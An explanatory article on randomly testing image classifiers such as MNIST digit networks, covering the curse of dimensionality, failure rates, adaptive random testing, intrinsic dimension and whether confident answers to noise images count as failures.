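# Random testing of image classifiers and the curse of dimensionality

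## What does it mean to test an image classifier at random?

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and names what it shows, choosing from a fixed list. A small, widely used example reads handwritten digits from MNIST, a public collection of grey-scale images, each 28 by 28 pixels. The program receives each image as 784 numbers, which give the brightness of each pixel from 0 (black) to 1 (white). It computes a score for each digit from 0 to 9 and returns the digit with the highest score. The ten scores are never negative and add up to one. *SINVAD* (Kang, Feldt and Yoo, 2020), a paper on generating test images, defines a classifier in these terms, as a function from the set of all images of a given size to the set of all possible lists of scores.

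Most image classifiers are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic. Training on labelled examples, not a programmer, sets the constants, called weights. Engineers can learn little about what a network will do by reading its code, so they test it by running it. They usually hold back some of the labelled images from training (10,000 in MNIST), run the trained network on them and count the correct answers. Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, note that a large, representative and correctly labelled test set is often very laborious or impossible to obtain. Researchers have therefore built tools that generate more test images automatically, and the simplest method is to sample images at random.

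Pixel space is the set of all images of a given size. It has one dimension for each pixel value, so the digits have a space of 784 dimensions, and each digit is a single point in it. The curse of dimensionality is the exponential growth in the number of points needed to cover a space as the number of variables rises. In a table with a fixed number of values for each variable, every added variable multiplies the number of entries. Richard Bellman named the curse in his work on dynamic programming, which solves long decision problems one stage at a time. A worked problem from Queen's University traces the phrase to the preface of his 1956 technical report. In *Functional Approximations and Dynamic Programming*, Bellman and Dreyfus (1959) ran short of fast computer memory at three variables. How much the curse matters to a tester depends on how the tester draws the images and judges the answers.

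### Random testing of ordinary software

In random testing, the tester draws inputs from a fixed probability distribution, regardless of the results of earlier tests. To test a square-root routine, one might run it on a few thousand random positive numbers and check that squaring each result gives back the original number. *A Survey on Adaptive Random Testing* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2020) lists Windows NT applications, embedded systems, SQL databases and Android apps among the software tested this way. The tester may want to estimate how reliable a program is in operation, or to trigger failures so that their causes can be fixed. Random testing has long been controversial as a way of finding bugs.

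A failure is a wrong answer on one input, such as the digit classifier returning 1 for a clear 7. The fault is the defect that causes it. In a conventional program, the fault is a programmer's mistake in the code. A neural network has no faulty line of that kind, and *Generating Latent Space-Aware Test Cases for Neural Networks using Gradient-Based Search* identifies the fault with a set of "wrong" weights instead. The paper adds that the training data may already contain the problem, as labelling errors or a systematic bias. If somebody had labelled a batch of 1s as 7s before training, the resulting weights would be the fault, and every later 1 that the network read as a 7 would be a failure. Testing reveals only failures. Tracing them back to a fault is a separate job, which is harder when the fault is spread over many weights.

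Huang and colleagues define the failure rate as the share of all possible inputs on which the software fails, which counts every input equally. For a classifier, it is safer to define it as the probability that an input drawn from a stated distribution causes a failure. The same digit classifier may have a much higher failure rate on digits written by six-year-olds than on digits written by bank clerks.

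A failure region is a connected set of inputs on which the classifier fails. If the network classifies a certain slanted 7 as a 1, and still does so after slight changes to the brightness of a few pixels, then the slanted 7 and its misclassified neighbours belong to one failure region. According to several studies that Huang and colleagues cite, failing inputs in conventional programs tend to cluster like this, in blocks or strips more often than as scattered points.

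That observation led to adaptive random testing, which spreads the tests out. In its original form, the tester draws a few candidate inputs at random, measures the distance from each to the nearest test already run, and runs the candidate with the greatest distance. If inputs near a passed test will probably pass too, a distant input is more likely to fail. *Invariant-Driven Automated Testing* (2026) still gives the clustering of failures as the reason to space tests evenly. The method is not strictly random, since earlier tests influence the next one. But it is much less directed than guided search, in which the tester chooses the next input from the classifier's response to earlier ones, for example by keeping any change that lowers the score of the correct digit.

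The evidence that failures cluster comes from conventional programs, so it does not settle how a neural network's failures are arranged in pixel space. Papers also use the term "failure region" differently. *VPP-ART* (2021), which describes a faster form of adaptive random testing, uses it for the set of all failing inputs, whether or not they connect. Speth and colleagues use it for a group of difficult test images that lie close together in a compressed representation of the images.

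### No rejected inputs and no specification

A well-built square-root routine correctly raises an error when given a negative number, because the input is outside the routine's domain. Riccio and Tonella contrast this with a neural network, which accepts any input of the right shape. In their example, a classifier of animal pictures receives a photograph of a car and returns the name of an animal without raising an error. The digit classifier behaves the same way. Given a letter Q, a cat shrunk to 28 by 28 pixels or a field of grey speckle, it produces ten scores that add up to one, none of which stands for "not a digit".

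Since the program does not separate valid inputs from invalid ones, people have to. Riccio and Tonella define a valid input as one to which a person who knows the field can confidently give one of the task's labels. For a digit classifier, an untidy 7 is valid but a Q is not. A valid input need not be realistic. A 7 with a grey bar painted across one corner may look like nothing anybody ever wrote, but it is still plainly a 7. Because the definition depends on confidence, it allows borderline cases, which square roots do not have. For example, one reader will confidently label a scrawl halfway between a 4 and a 9, and another will not.

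A classifier also has no specification. A test's oracle is the rule that decides whether an answer is wrong, and the oracle problem is the difficulty of obtaining such a rule. In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues sort the known remedies by where the rule comes from. It can come from a specification, as when the tester checks the square-root routine by squaring its output. Nobody has a formula like that for exactly which grids of 784 numbers show a 7. If somebody did, there would be little reason to train a network.

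An oracle can also be implicit. A crash is wrong whatever the input, so a tester can run an ordinary program on vast numbers of random inputs without working out the correct output for any of them. This is much of the appeal of random testing, and it is lost with a classifier that returns a digit for every input. If no other oracle is available, a person has to look at each picture and judge the answer, which is slow and expensive.

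The remaining option is to derive the right answer from one already known. The tester starts from a seed image, a real image with a known label, and alters it in a way that should not change the right answer. If the seed is a 3 and the tester adds a little noise, the expected answer is still 3. In this approach, called metamorphic testing, testers check a relation between two answers when they cannot check one answer on its own. Kang and colleagues observe that most methods for testing neural networks work this way, either by adding noise that a person can safely ignore or by making a change such as putting the same street scene in different weather.

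These tests assume that the altered image still belongs to the class of its seed, a property called label preservation. The assumption is usually fair for light noise. Larger changes can alter the label, though the image may still be valid. For example, closing the open side of a 3 produces a valid 8. The same problem arises when a tester asks an image generator for a 4 and gets an image that looks like a 9. Riccio and Tonella found that the tools they examined did not always preserve the label.

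Barr and colleagues compare practical oracles with an imaginary one that is always right. An oracle is sound if every answer it accepts is correct, and complete if it accepts every correct answer. For the 3 that has turned into an 8, the rule "the answer must match the seed" is neither. It is unsound because it accepts the answer 3, which is now wrong, and incomplete because it rejects 8, which is now correct. A tester who trusts this rule will count a working classifier as a broken one.

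### Three ways to draw an image at random

"Random testing" of an image classifier can mean any of three procedures, which have little in common except that they use random numbers.

The most literal method is the random-pixel test. The tester draws each of the 784 pixel values independently, for instance with every brightness from 0 to 1 equally likely, and gives the resulting image to the classifier. Any image could turn up, but as Kang and colleagues remark, most random grey-scale images look more like static than like digits, since meaningful images fill only a minute part of pixel space. Static has no correct label, so the oracle gives no verdict. Barr and colleagues allow for this by defining an oracle as a partial function, which need not give a value for every test. A tester who wants to count some answers to static as failures has to add a rule, such as a limit on the top score.

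In the random-noise test, the tester takes a seed image, say a 7 from the MNIST test set, and adds a small random number to each pixel. The expected answer is the seed's label. Because the altered images stay close to existing ones, the test cannot reveal anything about styles of handwriting far from any seed. The test is random only if the noise is drawn without reference to the classifier. An adversarial example contains noise computed specifically to make the network err, and tools such as DeepXplore and DLFuzz, both of which Riccio and Tonella studied, also use the network's internal activity or output to choose their changes. The two kinds of noise are easy to confuse because the altered 7 may look much the same to a person in either case, but results from one do not carry over to the other.

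The remaining procedure, the random-latent test, uses a generator, a trained model that turns a vector of numbers into an image resembling its training data. The space of such vectors is called the latent space. The tester draws a random vector, passes it through the generator and gives the resulting image to the classifier. In their experiments on MNIST, Kang and colleagues used vectors with 400 entries and drew each entry of a random starting vector from a standard normal distribution. The generated images tend to look like digits, but they come without labels, so someone still has to decide what each one shows. The generator used by Speth and colleagues takes a class label along with the vector. The tester can request a 4 and already know the expected answer, provided the generator does produce a 4. Speth and colleagues used random draws of this kind as the baseline for evaluating a guided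 search.

The same digit classifier therefore has a different failure rate under each procedure, and the complaint that "random testing fails" means something different for each. For random pixels, it means that the tester almost never obtains a picture with a right answer, so there is nothing to check the classifier's output against. Retraining the classifier would not help. For random noise, it means that the tester knows the right answer and the classifier keeps giving it. That may be because the noise is too weak a test or because the classifier copes well with noise, and a run of correct answers does not by itself distinguish the two. For random latent vectors, it mostly means that testing is inefficient. The pictures look like digits and the classifier reads nearly all of them correctly, so the tester needs a great many draws to find each failure. Some of those failures will then need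 a second look, because a picture that was meant to be a 4 and was classified as a 9 may actually show a 9.

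## How likely is a random image to land on a failure?

A computer stores the brightness of each pixel in an MNIST digit as a whole number from 0 (black) to 255 (white). With 256 choices for each of 784 pixels, there are 256^784 possible images, or about 10^1888. Colour images need three numbers per pixel, for red, green and blue, so a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values and about 10^7398 possible versions. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for classifiers of photographs, has 150,528 values and about 10^362,507 possible versions. A machine that had tested a billion images a second since the Big Bang would have tested about 4 × 10^26 images.

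These totals make it impossible to test every image, but random testing could still find failures. Its chance of doing so on each test depends on the share of images the classifier gets wrong or, if some images are more likely to be drawn than others, on the failure rate under the tester's distribution. Similarly, a pollster who interviews 1,000 random people learns about as much about a country of 300 million as about one of 5 million. If a classifier gave wrong answers to half of all 10^1888 digit-sized images, a tester drawing images uniformly at random would need two tests on average to find a failure.

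### From a failure rate to a waiting time

Write θ for that failure rate. A single test misses with probability 1 − θ. If the tester draws each image independently, n tests all miss with probability (1 − θ)^n, so the chance of at least one failure in n tests is

1 − (1 − θ)^n.

If θ is 1 in 1,000, then 1,000 tests find a failure with probability 63%, and the tester needs about 3,000 to reach 95%.

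Let W be the average number of tests needed to find a failure. The first test reveals one with probability θ. Otherwise, with probability 1 − θ, the tester is back at the start and still needs W more tests on average. So W = 1 + (1 − θ)W, which gives W = 1/θ. Chen, Kuo and Liu (2009), in *Application of a Failure Driven Test Profile in Random Testing*, call this average the F-measure and judge other methods against it. The number of tests needed varies widely around the average. When θ is small, about 37% of testers will still have found nothing after 1/θ tests.

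Neither formula contains the number of pixels, so a larger image makes failures harder to find only if it makes θ smaller. Whether it does depends on the shape of the failure regions.

### When the number of pixels matters

Suppose a digit classifier fails whenever ten particular pixels are all in the brighter half of their range, whatever the values of the other 774. If a test sets every pixel at random, each of the ten meets the condition with probability ½, independently of the rest, so the failure region fills 2^-10 of the space, or 1 part in 1,024. A tester would need about a thousand images on average to find a failure. The fraction would be the same for a photograph with 150,528 values, because the other 150,518 don't affect whether the classifier fails.

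A region that restricts k pixels to half their range fills 2^-k of the space. If all 784 pixels of the digit have to be in the correct half, the share falls to about 10^-236, and random testing takes an average of about 10^236 tests to land in the region. If each of the k pixels has to fall within a particular tenth of its range, the share is only 10^-k.

Random testing can easily find some failures that depend on a large number of pixels. Suppose a classifier fails on every image whose mean brightness is above 127.5, the midpoint of the scale. This failure depends on all 784 pixels, yet half of all images trigger it. Geometrically, the possible images fill a cube with 784 dimensions, and a flat boundary through the centre cuts the cube into two equal parts. The region on one side of a flat boundary is called a half-space. Unlike in the previous example, a bright pixel in one place can offset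 a dark one elsewhere. High dimension makes failures hard to find when many pixels must all meet their conditions at once and cannot offset one another.

Even a half-space becomes hard to hit once its boundary moves away from the centre. A single random pixel has a standard deviation of 73.9 brightness levels. Averaging 784 independent pixels divides this by the square root of 784, or 28, so the mean brightness of a random image has a standard deviation of about 2.6. If the classifier failed on images with a mean brightness above 135 instead of 127.5, about 1 random image in 450 would cause a failure. With a threshold of 140, about one in a million would, even though a single random pixel exceeds 140 about 45% of the time. Statisticians call this tightening of averages concentration, and in high dimensions it makes random images far more alike than the size of the space suggests.

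Rounded regions shrink even faster as the number of dimensions grows. A circle that touches all four sides of a square covers 79% of it, and a ball that touches every face of an ordinary cube fills 52%. In ten dimensions the figure is 0.25%, and in 784 it is about 10^-889. A failure region can therefore be connected, compact and wide enough to touch every face of the image space, and a random image will in practice never land in it.

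### Why random pixels do not make digits

Concentration also gives the quickest explanation of why the random-pixel test produces static. MNIST digits are thin pale strokes on a black background, and their mean brightness is about 33 on a scale from 0 to 255. (Programmers often subtract this mean as 0.1307, on a scale from 0 to 1.) That is nearly 36 standard deviations below the mean of a random image. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how likely an average of independent quantities is to fall far from its expected value, puts the chance of a random image being that dark below 10^-92, and the bound is loose. A digit twice as bright as the average would still be 23 standard deviations below the mean of a random image.

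A second calculation uses the black background of MNIST digits. A pixel counts as nearly black if its value is 25 or less. In a random image, this happens with probability 26/256, or about 0.10, for each pixel. A typical MNIST digit has more than 600 such pixels out of 784. For any particular set of 600 pixels, the chance that they are all nearly black is 0.1016^600, or about 10^-596. There are about 10^184 ways to choose 600 pixels out of 784. The chance that at least one of these sets is all nearly black is at most the sum of their separate chances (the union bound), which is about 10^-412. Most of the random images that did have 600 nearly black pixels would show scattered specks on black, not a digit.

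People can read a digit through a fair amount of static, so neither number is the share of pixel space that holds legible digits. For one particular digit shape made of 100 stroke pixels, the chance that those pixels average at least 60 levels brighter than the other 684 is roughly 10^-14. The result would be a grey digit behind heavy static, which perhaps only some readers could make out. The great many possible shapes raise the chance that some digit shows through. The true share therefore depends heavily on how much noise a reader will tolerate, and it could be hundreds of orders of magnitude above 10^-412 and still be very small.

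The next step does not depend on the exact figure. For a test to reveal a failure that a person could confirm, the image has to be legible and the classifier has to misread it. The probability of this is

P(legible) × P(misread, given legible).

Only the second factor depends on the classifier. If a good network misreads 1 legible image in 50 and a terrible one misreads half of them, a random image is 25 times more likely to expose the terrible one. But that difference hardly matters when the first factor is anywhere in the range just described. Nearly all the difficulty of finding a failure with random pixels comes from how small P(legible) is. How classifiers handle illegible images is a separate question.

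The first factor depends on how the tester draws the images as well as how many pixels they have. Suppose the tester still draws pixels independently, but makes each one black with probability 0.8 and white otherwise. The images now have roughly the right amount of black, and the chance of drawing any one black-and-white pattern with 150 white pixels rises from about 10^-236, under a fair coin, to about 10^-166. The pictures still show specks, because strokes are made of neighbouring white pixels, and independent draws don't make a pixel more likely to be white when its neighbours are. A tester who instead draws at random from the 10,000 MNIST test images, which lie in the same 784-dimensional space, gets a legible digit nearly every time.

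### The semantic manifold problem

Researchers who build test generators call this the semantic manifold problem. Kang and colleagues take the idea from Yoo's *SBST in the age of machine learning systems* (2019), a keynote at that year's workshop on search-based software testing (SBST). A manifold is a smooth surface, possibly with many dimensions, inside a larger space. The semantic manifold is the part of pixel space whose images are meaningful for the task. Riccio and Tonella use its small size to explain why generators that move through pixel space produce invalid images.

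Random testing is hard both because the manifold is small and because nobody can write down where it ends. Many conventional programs also reject nearly all random inputs. A random string of characters is hardly ever a valid date, but a programmer can state the rule for dates and generate only strings that obey it. Kang, Feldt and Yoo point out in *Deceiving Humans and Machines Alike* that the lack of such a rule for images also makes it hard to search for useful ones, since the search has no boundary to stay inside. In the lecture slides *Test Adequacy & Input Generation for DNNs*, Yoo contrasts ordinary software, whose inputs a tester can sample, search for or synthesise, with systems that take in the physical world, and asks whether randomly sampled inputs would even be relevant to such systems.

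An experiment by Kang and colleagues shows that guiding the search does not solve the problem by itself. They started from random pixel values and altered them one at a time, keeping each change that brought the image closer to a target score. The score measured how unusual the network's internal activity was compared with its activity on the training images. The search scored well, but its image still looked like static. A search through a generator's latent space scored about as well and produced something like a digit. Legibility was judged by eye on example images, so the experiment gives no success rate. Still, it shows that a search in pixel space can meet a numerical goal while staying far from the manifold, because the goal does not include legibility.

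The papers do not all mean the same thing by the manifold. *Deceiving Humans and Machines Alike* includes only realistic images, which a reasonable person would accept as a natural part of the dataset. Riccio and Tonella's valid images need not be realistic, so their manifold includes the 7 with a grey bar across one corner, which the first paper's manifold probably excludes.

The word "manifold" is slightly misleading for valid images because it suggests a surface with no thickness, which would fill none of the space. A legible 7 stays legible if any of its 784 pixels changes a little. The valid images therefore form something more like a thick sheet, which extends a short way in every direction and a long way in only a few.

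### How many directions do real images vary in?

The number of long directions is called the intrinsic dimension. *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux, 2025) defines it as the number of coordinates needed to describe the manifold near any one of its points. The surface of a cylinder sits in three-dimensional space but has an intrinsic dimension of 2, because a height and an angle are enough to locate a point on it. For handwriting, the coordinates might correspond roughly to features such as slant, stroke width and loop size, but they may not match anything so easy to name.

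Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, estimated this number for common image collections and found it very low compared with the number of pixels. Their published code includes a method by Levina and Bickel based on how the number of neighbours grows with distance. Doubling the distance from a point doubles the number of neighbours within that distance on a line, multiplies it by 4 on a flat sheet, and multiplies it by 2^d in d dimensions. The method uses this relationship to estimate d from the distances between images. If T_j is the distance from an image to its j-th nearest neighbour, the average of ln(T_k/T_j) over the k − 1 nearer neighbours estimates 1/d. To check their tools, Pope and colleagues also ran them on artificial images from a generator whose input vector had a known length. Images made from 16 numbers cannot vary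 in more than 16 independent directions, so an estimate well above 16 would have revealed a fault in the tool.

Later estimates disagree by about a factor of ten. Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux compared eight methods on MNIST images of the digit 1. Seven gave an intrinsic dimension of roughly 8 to 15, and the eighth gave 85. Methods based on diffusion models, which are image generators that learn to remove noise, also give high numbers. The researcher adds a little noise to an image many times and records the direction in which the model would move each noisy version to clean it. These directions point back towards the sheet, at right angles to it. The number of independent directions is the number of dimensions that lead off the sheet, and subtracting it from 784 gives the intrinsic dimension. Using this method, *Hardness of Learning Neural Networks under the Manifold Hypothesis* (2024) gets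 values from 66 for the 1s to 120 for the 2s. *Intrinsic Dimension Estimation for Radio Galaxy Zoo using Diffusion Models* (2025) also reports 66 for the 1s, but 152 for the 9s, compared with 104 in the 2024 paper.

The galaxy paper adds that maximum-likelihood methods, which include Levina and Bickel's, severely underestimate the dimension of image datasets. A plausible reason is that MNIST has only about 6,000 training images of each digit, and in a hundred dimensions 6,000 points are so sparse that even nearest neighbours are far apart, and the sheet may curve between them. The diffusion methods could overestimate the dimension, because they may count variations too small for a reader to notice, such as the shading along the edge of a stroke. The true value for digits is therefore uncertain, though every estimate is well below 784.

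The disagreement over d makes no practical difference when pixels are chosen at random. In a crude model, an image counts as close to the sheet if it is within a tenth of the brightness range in every direction that leads off it. The share of such images is then about 10^-(784 − d), which is 10^-769 if d is 15 and 10^-684 if d is 100. The disagreement would matter a great deal to a tester who could stay on the sheet, because trying ten positions along each direction takes 10^15 images if d is 15 and 10^100 if d is 100. Staying on the sheet removes most of the dimensions, but if the higher estimates are right, far too many remain to cover exhaustively.

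The number of pixels is also a poor guide to how varied the images are. *Hardness of Learning Neural Networks under the Manifold Hypothesis* compared images at different sizes and found that, for some datasets, shrinking them reduced the pixel count faster than the intrinsic dimension. This would happen if extra pixels mostly recorded the same shapes in finer detail. For example, doubling the width and height of a digit image raises the number of possible images from 10^1888 to about 10^7552 without adding new styles of handwriting.

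### Does spreading the tests apart help?

The formula 1/θ assumes independent draws. Adaptive random testing is meant to find a failure in fewer tests by spreading the tests out. In the version that Chen and colleagues describe, the tester draws ten candidates for each new test and runs the one farthest from the tests already run. Drawing more than ten brings little further benefit. Another version sets an exclusion zone around every earlier test and discards candidates that fall inside. Both versions assume that failing inputs form contiguous regions.

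The assumption has some mathematical support for neural networks. A standard image classifier is a continuous function, so a small enough change to the image produces only a small change in the scores. If the network misreads a 7 as a 1 by a clear margin, it will therefore misread all sufficiently similar images in the same way. But continuity does not determine how similar the images must be, or whether the failures form one compact region or millions of thin slivers. Earlier studies cited by Chen and colleagues found that adaptive random testing works best when all the failures are in a single compact region, and that it gets worse as the regions become more numerous or more elongated.

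Even a perfect spread of tests would only about halve the average number needed to find a failure. Suppose the failures occupy a share θ of the space and the tester has no idea where. Before testing begins, each test has a chance θ of hitting a failure wherever the tester places it, so n tests have a combined chance of at most nθ. A perfect spread would achieve exactly that, with the first failure equally likely to turn up at any point from the first test to test number 1/θ. Plain random testing needs 1/θ tests on average, and a perfect spread needs about half as many. Chen and Merkel (2008) proved a limit of this kind in *An Upper Bound on Software Testing Effectiveness*. If plain random testing needs 1,000 tests on average, no method that starts without information about where the failures are can bring the average much below 500.

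In practice, testers fall short of that limit, and the gap grows with the number of input variables. Chen and colleagues simulated programs with one to four numerical inputs by placing a failure region at random and counting the tests needed to hit it. Choosing the farthest candidate favoured the edges of the input space over the middle, and this bias grew with the number of dimensions. Drawing more of the candidates from the middle improved on the original method by an average of 1.65% with one input and 15% with four, which suggests how much the bias had hurt the original method.

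The sharpest criticism of adaptive random testing concerns computing time. Arcuri and Briand (2011), in *Adaptive Random Testing: An Illusion of Effectiveness?*, objected that the evidence for the method came from simulations or from programs with unrealistically high failure rates. (The failure rates that Chen and colleagues simulated ranged from 75% down to 1 in 20,000.) Arcuri and Briand ran nearly ten trillion tests on 3,727 programs containing planted errors. On a small textbook program that classifies triangles by the lengths of their sides, plain random testing found failures within milliseconds, while adaptive random testing took prohibitively long. Among small test sets of equal size, the adaptive sets were only slightly more likely to contain a failure.

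Measuring distances takes up the time. Generating ten candidates for each new test and comparing each candidate with every earlier test requires about 5n² distances for n tests, which is 500 million for 10,000 tests and 5 trillion for a million. A tester who draws images independently computes no distances and can use that time to run more tests.

Supporters of adaptive testing reasonably reply that its value depends on how long each test takes. If running the program or checking its output takes minutes, the time spent calculating distances is negligible, and avoiding even a third of the tests is worthwhile. Other researchers have tried to reduce the time spent on distances. *VPP-ART*, for instance, organises the earlier tests so that the tester does not have to compare each candidate with all of them. These replies justify the method when tests are slow and failure rates are fairly high,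 but they are less convincing when failures are rare. If θ is one in a million and each test takes a minute, even perfectly spread tests would take an average of 500,000 minutes, or nearly a year, to find a failure.

An image classifier runs in a fraction of a second, but if a person has to judge each answer, testing is slow and halving the number of tests would be valuable. Choosing the candidate farthest from earlier tests does little to help in pixel space, because distances between random images concentrate around their average and all the candidates are almost equally far away. For a program with a single input between 0 and 1, the distance between two random tests averages 0.33 with a standard deviation of 0.24, so some candidates are much farther from the earlier tests than others. For two random images with 784 pixels on the same scale, the distance averages 11.4, but the standard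 deviation is still only 0.24. Even with one earlier test to avoid, the farthest of ten candidates is typically only about 3% farther from it than an average candidate, and all ten are static.

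## Is a confident answer to a picture of pure noise a failure?

If a failure means a wrong label on a picture that a person can read, random pixels almost never produce a usable test, however bad the classifier is. But a tester could also require a classifier to be unsure about an image with nothing in it. By that standard, a digit classifier fails if it labels static as an 8 with a score of 0.99, and the first random image may reveal the failure.

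The second oracle needs a cut-off. A digit classifier is least confident when it gives every digit a score of 0.1. Researchers often choose a cut-off that 95% of real test images exceed, then count how many meaningless images also exceed it. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) did this for four networks in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*. They made half of their noise images by shuffling the pixels of training images and half by drawing pixels uniformly at random, then blurred them all and stretched the contrast to the full range.

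| Training images | Average top score, real test images | Average top score, noise | Noise images above the cut-off | Average tests to first failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 0.991 | 0.463 | under 0.05% | over 2,000 |
| SVHN (photographed house numbers) | 0.980 | 0.720 | 32.5% | 3.1 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs, 10 classes) | 0.949 | 0.825 | 81.8% | 1.2 |
| CIFAR-100 (small photographs, 100 classes) | 0.751 | 0.614 | 92.8% | 1.1 |

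The last column is 1/θ, where θ is the share of noise images above the cut-off. By this measure, four in five tests of the CIFAR-10 network reveal a failure. A tester who counted only mistakes on legible pictures could run the same images through the same network and find no failures.

### Noise tends to land in a few classes

Borji and Lin (2019), in *White Noise Analysis of Neural Networks*, gave a million random-pixel images to a digit classifier that had scored 99.2% on the MNIST test set. The network classified most of them as 8. They suggest this may be because an 8 shares so much structure with other digits. *What do CNN neurons learn* (2020) describes more extreme cases among small networks trained on CIFAR-10 photographs. A network trained to distinguish cats from dogs classified every noise image as a cat, and one trained on all ten classes classified nearly all of them as birds.

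Concentration may explain the network's answers to static. These networks apply the same small filters all over the image and pool the results, and over many positions one field of static averages out to much the same as another. The network would then give nearly the same answer every time, and a thousand random-pixel tests would reveal little more than the first few. If static instead triggered none of the network's feature detectors, only the constant that the last layer adds to each class's score would remain, and the class with the largest constant would win. *What do CNN neurons learn* rules this out for the bird class, whose constant was not the largest.

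The answers are not arbitrary, though. When Borji and Lin averaged the noise images that the network had assigned to each digit, the averages for 0 to 7 visibly resembled those digits. Matching real test digits to the ten averages gave the right label 25.8% of the time, compared with 10% for random guessing. People's mistakes about noise show similar patterns. *Learning visual biases from human imagination* (2014) averages noise images that workers mistook for a given object to estimate what they expect the object to look like. If the classifier has to choose a digit, a guess is reasonable, and only its confidence can be considered a failure.

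Borji and Lin also tried seven networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Across a million noise images, each network left between 539 and 999 of the classes unused. This result is weak evidence about ordinary static, because they built the images from wave-like patterns and made them 32 pixels wide, whereas the networks were trained on images 224 pixels wide.

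### Images evolved to fool a classifier

In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (2014), Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune gave the best-known demonstration that a network can confidently classify meaningless images. They produced the images with an evolutionary algorithm, which is a guided search, so the images are not random tests. The algorithm started from random pixels and stored the highest-scoring image found so far for each class. It repeatedly picked a stored image, altered some pixels at random and ran the result through the network. If the new image scored higher for any class than the stored one, it replaced the stored image for that class.

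On a digit network with an error rate of 0.94%, every run produced static-like images for all ten digits, each scoring at least 99.99%, in fewer than 50 generations. AlexNet, then a well-known ImageNet network, was harder to fool this way. After 20,000 generations, the median score across the 1,000 classes was 21.59%, although images for 45 classes reached 99% or more.

A second version of the search evolved small formulas that computed each pixel's colour from its position. The resulting images had stripes and repeated shapes, and after 5,000 generations their median score on AlexNet was 88.11%. Some contained a hint of the class, such as red stitching on white for a baseball, but people who had not been told the class would not have named it.

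These experiments prove that such images exist, but they don't measure how often a random draw would produce one. The long searches on AlexNet suggest that high-scoring static is rare for that network. Nguyen and colleagues' main hypothesis is that a classifier divides all of pixel space among its classes, including the vast parts that contain no training images. An image can lie in the region assigned to "baseball", far from any decision boundary, without looking like a baseball.

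Retraining the networks with an extra class for fooling images made no difference on digits. Through fifteen rounds, each new network still classified newly evolved fooling images as digits with 99.99% confidence. On ImageNet, one round cut the median confidence from 88.1% to 11.7%, possibly because the evolved patterns are easier to tell from photographs than from handwritten digits.

### Why confidence can grow far from the training data

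Hein and colleagues proved that the structure of a large family of networks leads to high confidence far from the training data. These networks are built from ReLUs, units that pass on a positive number unchanged (when they are called active) and replace a negative one with zero. As long as the same units are active, the network computes a single linear formula. The space of inputs therefore splits into a finite number of flat-sided regions, each with its own formula.

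Take an image x and multiply all its pixel values by a growing number α, so that it moves away from black in a straight line. The regions are convex, which means that a straight line cannot leave one and come back. Since there are finitely many, the line must eventually enter a region that it never leaves. From then on, the raw score for class k is

α⟨v_k, x⟩ + a_k,

where v_k and a_k are constants for that region and ⟨v_k, x⟩ is a weighted sum of the original pixel values. Unless two classes tie exactly, one has the largest weighted sum, and its lead over the others grows in proportion to α.

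The network's last step, softmax, takes the exponential of each raw score and rescales the results to add up to one. With ten classes, if the top raw score leads each of the other nine by g, the top softmax score is 1/(1 + 9e^−g). That is 0.10 with no lead, 0.94 with a lead of 5 and 0.9996 with a lead of 10. As α grows, the top softmax score approaches 1 for almost every starting image.

Pixel values have a maximum, so an image cannot be scaled up indefinitely, and the theorem does not directly apply to images. Hein and colleagues therefore measured how much they had to scale up uniform random images before the top score reached 99.9%. The median factor was 1.5 for the digit network, 8.1 for CIFAR-10 and 28.1 for the house numbers. They then reduced every pixel value above the maximum to the maximum, which made the images valid again. Between 98.7% and 99.9% of these images still had a top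 score above 95%.

Multiplying pixel values by 1.5 and then clipping them turns about a third of the pixels pure white and brightens the rest. The digit network that almost never exceeded the cut-off on blurred noise was thus highly confident about bright, sharp static. Even among images that nobody would call a digit, the failure rate depends heavily on the distribution the tester draws from.

Confident answers to noise are not inevitable, despite the theorem and the measurements. Hein and colleagues showed that networks whose scores depend on an image's distance from the training examples give nearly equal scores to all classes when the image is far away. For ordinary networks, they mixed noise images into the training data and penalised confident answers to them. The CIFAR-10 network's average top score on noise fell from 0.825 to 0.100, the lowest possible, while its error rate on real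 images stayed at 8.87%. But they could still find images near the noise images with an average top score of 0.985. Training on the most confidently classified image found near each noise image reduced that average to 0.112.

### Is static an easy case for current detectors?

Many systems leave the classifier unchanged and add a separate detector that rejects its answers on unfamiliar input. One popular detector takes the features, which are the numbers the network computes just before its raw scores, and measures their Mahalanobis distance from the average for the nearest class. This distance allows for the usual spread of the features in each direction. If it is too large, the detector rejects the image.

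*In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) presents a set of synthetic images that any such detector should reject. Surprisingly many detectors handled them poorly, especially those that did well on unfamiliar photographs. *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) reports 17 of these tests on 39 ImageNet classifiers, counting a test as failed if the detector accepted at least 10% of the images. With the standard Mahalanobis detector, only four classifiers passed all 17 tests, and five failed every one.

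Part of the problem was the overall size of the features. Images with little variation, such as a black or single-coloured frame, often produce small features. In many networks, small features give a small distance, so a blank frame can be mistaken for a familiar image. Müller and Hein rescaled every feature vector to the same length before measuring distances. After this, 19 of the 39 classifiers passed all the tests, although two still failed 15 tests.

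The totals combine noise with blank frames, so a classifier that failed several tests may still reliably reject uniform or Gaussian static. They show that current networks can handle such images with a simple correction, but that pairing a strong classifier with a respected detector does not guarantee this. We therefore can't assume that a classifier handles static without testing it.

Blank images have also caused trouble for detectors that flag images to which a model assigns a low probability. Nguyen and colleagues had hoped this method would expose fooling images, which should be very improbable. *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) reports that, on CIFAR-10, likelihood-based detection is still biased towards simple images with constant backgrounds. The paper's own detector avoids this bias. Of the synthetic distortions tested, it did worst on fog and altered contrast, which are both much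 closer to what a working camera might record than random pixels are.

### Should confident answers to noise count?

Kang and colleagues argue that a confident answer to pure noise should not count as a failure. They hold that testing exists to find realistic situations in which a system fails, and that constructing a noise-like image that gets a confident "cheetah" is easy but teaches us nothing about the system in use. They are right that pure static is unrealistic, because a working camera does not produce each pixel independently.

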